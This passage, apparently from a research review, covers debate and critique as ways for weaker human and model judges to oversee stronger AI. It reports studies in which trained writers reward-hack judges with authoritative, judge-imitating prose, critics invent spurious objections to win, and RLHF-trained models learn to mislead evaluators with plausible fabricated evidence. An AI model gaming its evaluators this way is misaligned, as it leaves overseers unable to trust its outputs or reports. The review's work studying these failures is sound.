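About half the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. Among mainstream judges, 60% did. Having an opponent prevented many of these changes, as mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. This difference is the study's best evidence that a second side can correct a one-sided account. Sceptics changed their answers in much the same way in debates and consultancies.

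The same figures show how much the result depends on the consultant being wrong half the time, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out. Across all consultancies, judges were right 84% of the time after a consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% after one argued for the wrong answer. If people responded the same way to a real assistant, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than these debates did. Adding an opponent helps most when the adviser is unreliable or nobody knows how reliable it is.

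### Ten little-known scientific topics

Most people had firm views on COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues instead chose ten topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and the fastest supercomputers. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement. They took the true statements from specialist sources but did not have experts check the pairs.

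Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each turn was at most 100 words. Unlike Rahman's judges, each person saw only one debate, so nobody got better with practice.

| Procedure | Sample | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted *p* |
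|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The debates moved people toward the true statement but did not make them reliable at identifying it. In the debate condition, 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even after adjusting for the number of tests the team ran. But the group began below the 50% expected from guessing and finished with 53 of 92 people right. Guessing would produce a result at least that good about 9% of the time.

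Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The paper reports no direct test comparing the two for human judges. The debate group finished nine points ahead, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 15 points. Measured by change from the start, the gap is 19 points, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. That was partly because only 47 of its 92 judges held the correct general belief, compared with 48 of 80 in the consultancy group.

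People who began with the wrong general belief seemed to gain more. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still less than half, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the correct belief. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Rahman and colleagues found no such difference between believers and sceptics, so it is unclear which kind of reader benefits more.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates. Growing confidence after hearing only one side is therefore not a reliable sign that a reader has learned anything.

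The third row of the table is for questions that test whether people had changed their minds about the wider topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, they might answer a question about a crash in 2000. The true statement described the flight as commercial, and the false one described it as a test flight. Such questions were answered correctly by 58.4% of people, which could be due to chance.

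### One side always had to defend something false

In the supersonic debate, an opponent supplied missing context. One side argued that the United States had funded research in the 1970s and dropped it after deciding that supersonic passenger flight was not viable. The other replied that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976, and that a US ban had kept it off lucrative routes across the country. A reader who saw only the first argument would have had no reason to think of Concorde.

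But besides leaving Concorde out, the first side gave a false account of the aircraft when it argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The opponent was therefore correcting a false claim as well as filling a gap. Neither study sorted the debates by which of these changed people's minds, so the gains don't measure how well opponents repair omissions.

In both studies, as in the story debates, one side was always wrong, so the honest debater always had a fault to expose. This format also forces the other debater to attack a true claim, and two of the transcripts Rahman and colleagues published show what that debater may say.

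The first claim, which is true, was that most patients who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The debater assigned to call it false argued that antibodies can fade quickly and do not guarantee protection. The other side persuaded the judge, who had at first thought the claim false, that it was true.

The second claim, labeled false in the dataset, was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. Here too the debater arguing that the claim was false talked about how long antibodies last, conceding that men may produce more at first but citing research that their levels fall faster. The judge initially answered "false" but switched to "true" after deciding that this debater was trying to "shift the focus away" from the claim, which counted as a mistake in the study.

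The added context was similar in both debates, and neither judge let it decide the verdict. One judge was marked right and the other wrong. The second claim is arguably a half-truth, accurate about the first weeks and misleading about later ones, but the judge could answer only "true" or "false", whereas RADAR's judge could call the post about Klitschko's medal half-true. These debates therefore can't show whether people recognise when a text leaves out something material but every sentence in it is correct.

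### Voting and talking it over

Confidence-weighted voting produced the highest human accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues, but the votes were simulated. The team took 216 individual judgements it had already collected, grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, and calculated what each trio would have decided. Each person's vote counted in proportion to their stated confidence, so one person at 90 would outvote two at 40.

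The rise of 19 points under both kinds of voting overstates what voting adds. The same 216 people, counted one by one, improved by 13 points. Much of the difference is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*).

When each reader has a 46% chance of being right, the majority is right only 44% of the time. When that chance is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time. Voting therefore enlarges any improvement that crosses 50%, but it could lower accuracy on a question where most readers are still misled after the debate.

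Weighting judgements by confidence makes sense only if confident people are more often right, which they were after debates. In pooled data, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85. Only about a quarter of judgements reached that level of confidence.

Discussion helped less than voting did. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. (The paper gives a total of 507 participants, though the groups in its results add up to 493.)

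### Model judges with and without assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to models, which started out much more accurate than people, probably because their training data included the facts. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates (*p* = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance (*p* = .068), and it fell slightly more after consultancies. The accuracy of GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly. Each figure is based on roughly 200 judgements.

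Some small models responded to the order of the arguments more than to their content. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates. The model was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

Both teams also tried to give models the beliefs of human readers. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of their real participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

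After consultancies, personas raised the models' agreement with the corresponding person from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, models agreed with that person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The gain in accuracy after debates is therefore hard to explain as better imitation of human judgement, and it may not carry over to other subjects.

Carro and colleagues assigned models a true or false general belief and got very different results from different models. Among judges given a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models to answer "authentically" from the assigned belief, but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The team acknowledges that the results may partly reflect which instruction a model followed. A model playing a sceptic therefore seems a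 poor stand-in for a sceptical reader when testing whether a critique works.

### When the correct judge is outnumbered

The team also put model judges on panels, giving most members either the true or the false belief. The judges read a debate, answered individually and then discussed it for three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%.

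Minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer more often (25.8% of cases) than those with the false belief adopted it (17.7%). In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This difference was not statistically significant after correction, so it is more a warning sign than an established result. There is better evidence that forcing a panel to agree does harm. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = .022), although this counts the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong.

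Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found the same tendency in discussions between models of different abilities. Models often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading each other's reasoning, and accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

Mixed panels did better in the study by Carro and colleagues. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = .006), and minorities with the false belief switched to the majority view more often than minorities with the true one. The team varied the judges' personas as well as the models, so either could explain the improvement.

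Variety is not always necessary. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels on evaluating written reasoning. In one panel, three samples of one model discussed their verdicts, with the same model as moderator. Their F1 was 82.3, 13 points above the best single verdict, mainly because their detection rate rose. The result may differ from Carro's because the samples noticed different faults and could share them, whereas most members of Carro's worst panels started with the same false belief.

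*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared mistakes limit a vote. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and *ρ* measures how strongly their mistakes coincide, the variance of the panel's error is

*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

If judges make independent mistakes (*ρ* = 0), a panel of three has a third of the variance of a single judge. If *ρ* is 0.8, a panel of three has 87% of a single judge's variance, and a panel of seven has 83%. The best three-judge panel in that study was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Carro's model panels likewise were not significantly more accurate with seven judges than with three.

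## Model critics arguing before weaker model judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic read an answer and choose whether to agree or disagree with it, whereas the debates on disputed claims always required one side to attack something true. The judge is a smaller or older model, but it sees the whole question and answer, so the critic can help only by pointing out something the judge would overlook.

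### A critic that may agree

The team used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. They checked programs against hidden tests and puzzle answers against the correct grids. One copy of a model wrote an answer, another criticized it, and the two argued for two rounds before the judge called the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer defended it without a critic. No model had to argue against its own assessment of an answer, which makes this consultancy a stronger baseline than the one in the story debates.

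| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's errors after consultancy | Judge's errors after debate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | +1.4 |
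| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. The changes for the other two could be due to chance, although the test could have missed a real gain of three to five points. Where debate helped, it was mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and hardly ever rejected a right answer in either format.

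For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge's instructions and size. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the writer's defence and build its own check. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and a judge the same size as the critic, the gain fell to 3.3 points. Both changes together reduced it to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 83 and 85 in all four setups, so the critic mainly made up for a weak judge or a poor prompt.

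### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of just trusting it. To measure checking, they had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code.

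| Critic | Critic's own errors | Judge's errors, answer alone | Judge's errors after one critique | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10.7% | 21.7% | 11.3% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1% | 24.2% | 9.2% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 37.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.3% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 82% | 31% |
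| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.7% | 25.1% | 22.6% | 67% | 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic made about as many. Those two judges also checked less after reading the critic's argument.

One programming task was to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. For three points, the total can't be less than 5, but the code accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and approved the code. In the debate, the critic argued that the code's lower limit was too low. The judge worked out the true limit, tried an input that neither debater had tested, and rejected the code.

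The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. The critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the code handled zero as a special case, although the code had no such line, and approved the answer with 99% confidence. As in the ordinary debate about Klitschko's medal, the critic supplied the missing fact but the judge still reached the wrong verdict.

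Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. No person checked Claude's ratings of the judges, though a drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large for rating errors to explain.

Whether a critic helped depended on its advantage over this particular judge. Being better at checking answers than at producing them does not explain the difference, since that was true of all five critics, including the two that gave no help. A team could measure a critic's advantage over its judge on a small sample with known answers before paying for the critic.

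The three successful judges also ended up with nearly the same error rates as their critics, so adopting the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well. A judge is useful when the critic might mislead it, but little in the setup encouraged these critics to do so. Their instructions said that the writer and critic could both win, and they were not trained to win.

### One critique instead of a debate

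For the three pairs that gained, the judge did as well after a single critique as after a full debate, and the two procedures produced the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to approval, but the error rate stayed almost the same.

Stopping after one critique cuts the cost by half to three-quarters. The figures below are per task and leave out the cost of writing the answer.

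| Writer and critic | Judge alone | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.48 | $1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.22 | $0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.035 | $0.059 |

Adding one critique to a judge working alone cost roughly $2 for each wrong verdict it prevented with Claude, 50 cents with Gemini and 5 cents with Qwen. It was also cheaper than consultancy, in which the writer argues in its own favour for two rounds.

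Adding a second consultant did not help the judge as the critic had. When two copies of the larger Qwen model each wrote and defended an answer separately, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could be chance. With two copies of the smaller model, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8. A second adviser had helped in the story debates, but those advisers had to defend opposite answers. Two Qwen consultants might defend the same wrong answer, and neither had to look for faults in the other's.

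### Missed flaws and invented ones

All five critics approved wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all the answers the critic reviewed, and the other columns are calculated from the same counts.

| Critic | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
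| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 0.8% | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7.2% | 3.5% | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.0% | 10.7% | 63% | 16% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.2% | 1.7% | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 17.3% | 3.0% | 47% | 4% | 83% |

These false-alarm rates are far below the 100% that Pradhan and Goley found among models asked to review valid statistical claims. The tasks and models differ, so the critics' permission to agree may not fully explain the gap. That permission does seem to have helped the judge. Claude Opus 4.5, judging alone, often rejected right answers to puzzles that it couldn't solve. After one critique, it approved right answers 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often. Much of the benefit therefore came from a critic confirming that an answer was sound, which a critic told to find fault can't do.

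The critics rarely invented objections to puzzle answers. They did so more often with code, as CriticGPT had also done. In a typical invented objection, the critic traced through correct code, skipped a step and got a wrong result. In one debate the writer pointed out the skipped step, and the critic repeated the faulty trace. Elasky and colleagues suspect that critics invent more objections to code because false ones are more likely to get past the judge. A made-up rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the worked examples, but a judge that doesn't run the program can find a made-up trace convincing.

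In 85% to 100% of the approvals of wrong answers that the team reviewed, the critic had accepted the writer's way of setting up the problem and checked the answer against that. A critic of the minister's claim could fail in the same way. If it accepts the peak of 120 as the starting point, it will confirm the 15% cut without checking the opening debt.

### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

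In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how judges respond when they read only a case in favour of an answer. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right. The team kept each answer the same and varied its explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
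|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled judges as much as an argument built with one of 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had first called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was empty padding.

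Explanations made judges readier to accept answers of every kind, and it isn't clear that they changed how well judges told right from wrong. The team separated the two effects with signal detection theory, which calculates

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*), and

*c* = ½ × [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)],

where *W* and *R* are the shares of wrong and right answers rejected, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a lower bar for acceptance. For the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification moves *c* from about −0.46 to −0.84, while *d′* barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61.

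Overall accuracy fell by less than two points on average, because judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A team that tracked only accuracy would miss a drop of about 13 points in how often judges detected wrong answers.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but Luna became too accepting on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried warning judges to be careful and having them solve the question before reading the answer, but neither protected them reliably.

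Consultancy had the same effect on Claude Opus 4.5 in the puzzle experiment. When the writer added a defence to its answer, the judge rejected right answers in 2.5% of cases instead of 21.0%, but it approved wrong ones in 27.7% instead of 16.0%. A critic's objection can counteract this. But Cai's team tested only explanations that supported an answer, so it is unclear whether plausible objections make judges reject answers too readily.

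### Training the writer and the critic together

A model rewarded by a judge that accepts plausible explanations can learn to write them whether or not its answers are right. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent it. They trained the debaters, whereas the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, also led by Kenton, used models without further training.

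A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both writer and critic. The writer solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic then wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times and stayed fixed throughout training. Each side's reward was the share of judgments in its favor, so if six went to the writer, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained directly from beating the writer, as the economists' argument for disclosure requires.

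| Source of the training reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on true answers, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. This is a small gain in absolute terms. The team treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is, and they did only one training run with true answers.

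With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its best, which is the more useful result. Without one, the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The writer learned to use authoritative language and to write as if it were the judge, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, these habits did not become dominant, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference alone would indicate.

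The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guesswork. Unlike accuracy, it drops sharply when a judge begins to approve nearly everything. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 70 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a coefficient of 0.58. If it later approves 74 right ones and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77%, but its coefficient falls to 0.24.

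### Critics that learn to win

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that training a critic this way will teach it to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess.

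The word limits kept the contest balanced. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the writer's accuracy held up. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. A critic of a long report might have room to name one missing fact but not to show why it changes the conclusion.

Even under a word limit, the reward mattered more than the instructions. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm sound solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps the writer really had skipped, but also complained about supposed ambiguities in the question. A critic trained with a prompt to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Telling a critic that it may report "nothing important is missing" will therefore achieve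 little if training rewards it only when the judge rejects the text.

In another experiment, the team kept the writer fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Saunders and colleagues had found a gap between recognizing that an answer is flawed and explaining how, and there may be a further gap between recognizing the right verdict and persuading a judge of it.

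Giving the writer a rebuttal improved both the judge's reliability and the writer's accuracy when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and keeping its reply under 50 words. In early tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had shown no advantage. The weakened judge was easy to fool, and the critic often invented quotations or errors that the writer could then dispute. This result qualifies the finding that one critique is enough, which came from critics not trained to win.

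In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, training had a less reassuring result. The writer's answers to mathematics problems improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton's team attributes the difference partly to the easier problems in that work, most of which the model could solve before training. Better answers also don't prove that the criticism is honest, because a writer may still gain by being right even when the critic attacks everything. Such a critic is of little use to someone who reads the critiques to find omissions.

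### Selecting persuasive critiques without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study the same pressures. In 2026 it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model score the results. The group then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most convincing option from a random handful. If a side draws *n* times from a pool of *N* options, the chance that it picks the option ranked *r*-th from the bottom is

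(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, a single draw is the most convincing one 2% of the time, and the best of ten draws is the most convincing one 18% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, imitates stronger training without changing the model.

On programming questions with no critic, choosing more convincing solutions made the writer less accurate, which is another case of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique had no measurable further effect on accuracy. A rebuttal helped on programming questions and grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the writer more time to think worked better than debate.

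Stronger critics showed no effect, but this is not conclusive because the main results cover only 28 questions and the estimates grow noisier as the critic becomes more selective. Adding many more questions would be expensive, at about $500 each.

The critics also had no private space for reasoning, because of the cost. They often announced several flaws and withdrew each one before finding the real error, and by then the judge had become less likely to believe them. An omission critic that lists trivial gaps before the important one could lose its reader's trust in the same way.

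A fixed critic was enough in Arcadia's simulation, but in Kenton's preliminary trials, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. A likely reason for the difference is that a model in training can find a weakness in a fixed critic and use it on every problem, while Arcadia's method only selects among answers already written for one question. Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't capture tricks that carry over from question to question.

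### Tasks with a right answer

The code, logic and mathematics tasks in these debates all have answers that a program or an answer key can check. None of the teams tested whether critics help weaker judges notice omissions in prose. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate might, for example, bring out a hidden assumption in a research proposal. Kenton and colleagues warn that without a checkable answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell merely plausible arguments from sound ones.

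A critique of code can give the judge an input to test, such as zero. No test case can settle whether an omission from a text is material, so an unsound argument that the omission is material may be as hard to expose as a made-up trace of a program.

Even mathematics was difficult when the reasoning mattered as well as the result. In a pilot by Elasky's team, one critic accepted a proof because its final number was right, but didn't check the step the proof depended on. An answer key would mark both the solution and the critic's approval as correct.

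Errors in the answer key can also distort the results. In an earlier test on a popular set of programming problems, debate appeared to make a judge approve 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The team traced this to faults in the test set. They had models review all 1,140 problems, and the models found at least one flaw in 646, most often an ambiguous instruction. Some answers marked wrong in the key had followed the instructions correctly.

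## Persuasive but wrong critiques and the people who judge them

A person reading a critique of a summary usually has to rely on how convincing it sounds and on whatever part of the source they have time to read. A convincing but wrong critique can therefore turn a correct judgement into a mistaken one.

### Three ways for a critique to be wrong

A critique can assert something false, ask for something that the text already contains, or supply a true fact that doesn't matter. Suppose a town library opens on Sundays for a trial year, and an official summarises the report on it: "Average visits rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a week. The extra staffing cost £40,000. The council will decide in May whether to continue." The report supports every sentence, and nothing else in it would change a reader's conclusion. A critic might still object:

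- "The summary should say that visits were back to 1,000 a week by the end of the trial." According to the report, they were not.
- "The summary does not say what the trial cost." The second sentence does.
- "The summary leaves out that visits dropped to 800 a week in August." They did, but they drop every August, and the year before they had dropped to 700.

A councillor can refute the claim about the end of the trial by opening the report, and the complaint about cost by rereading the summary. But the same checks would confirm the critic's point about the August figure, which is in the report but missing from the summary. If the official adds it, many readers will conclude that the public was losing interest. To prevent that, the official would also have to include the previous August's figure of 700, which the critic left out.

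The August objection is therefore also a half-truth. The critic picked one month out of twelve, much as the minister picked the year in which the debt peaked. The minister's omission was exposed by adding the missing fact and checking whether the conclusion survived. That test gives the wrong answer here, because the August figure would change many readers' minds, and only someone who also knows about the previous August would see that it is immaterial. Critics select the context they add, so a critique can also mislead by omission.

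### Which errors AI reviewers make

Studies of code and scientific papers suggest that critics' false claims are often a smaller problem than true claims that don't justify rejecting the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 reviews in which AI models had rejected correct changes to software. In 18, the model named a real defect that the official solution also had, and in five it named a real defect outside the task. Only one review described a defect that did not occur. Most of the 27 were therefore like the August objection, true but not a reason for rejection. That classification is debatable, since a defect in the official solution is still a defect, and the people sorting the reviews often disagreed about what lay outside the task.

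*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had an expert panel judge AI reviewers' objections to research papers without planted errors. For most reviewers, the panel generally called under 10% of objections clearly false, but mathematical objections were false more often. For the leading systems, 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections.

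A critic can give readers a long list of objections even when few of them are false. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 machine-learning papers, nearly nine per paper, and 12 were clearly false. A more structured prompt cut the total to 69 and the clearly false ones to nine, but the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

How serious an objection sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated review comments for correctness, significance and evidence. The top-rated human reviewers' comments were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 points lower on correctness but raised more significant issues. Invented references were once a useful warning sign, but they have become rare in at least one setting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial of AI reviews at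 a large conference, reports that a check of 1,356 citations found one fake.

False reports can overwhelm the people who have to check them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share it could confirm below 5%. In the paper's own work, more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that a security hole existed, even though some had been assigned to refute the claim, and a single practical test showed that they were wrong.

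### How people responded to wrong explanations in 2023

In an early experiment on this problem, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge whether factual claims were true. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help:

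- no help
- ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program
- an explanation in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the paragraphs together with the single explanation

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same paragraphs, and its single verdict on each claim was right 78% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the 2023 version used, so the results matter mainly for what they show about readers.

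| Help | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Readers' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, readers were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, and the explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, readers did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

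Showing readers both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. At these rates, readers are more accurate with one explanation than with two opposed ones if the single explanation is right more than 60% of the time. It has to be right more than about 70% of the time for readers to do better with it than with the paragraphs.

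Some of the protection came from how poorly ChatGPT argued for wrong answers. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft had visited it. To argue that this was false, ChatGPT cited proposed missions as proof of a second visit and said that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim. In about 27% of the reasons readers gave for choosing between opposed explanations, they had noticed that both sides supported the same answer. About 41% of the readers who rejected a wrong single explanation did so because it contradicted itself. A more consistent model would give readers fewer of these clues.

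### Answers trained to win approval, 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, can remove such clues without anyone intending it. RLHF rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. The team trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's ratings of similar arguments and another based on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they based the reward on a few simple tests like those people tend to run.

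Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program. On tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong output much more often after it.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
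| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The evaluators also became fully confident in wrong answers more often. The trained model contradicted itself less, invented more plausible evidence, and picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. When training rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less.

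Wen and colleagues trained models to defend answers rather than attack them, so their experiment did not test whether a critic rewarded for human approval would learn to raise spurious objections. Such a critic might well do so, because critics trained to win over model judges did.

### Reviewers who saw AI findings, 2025 and 2026

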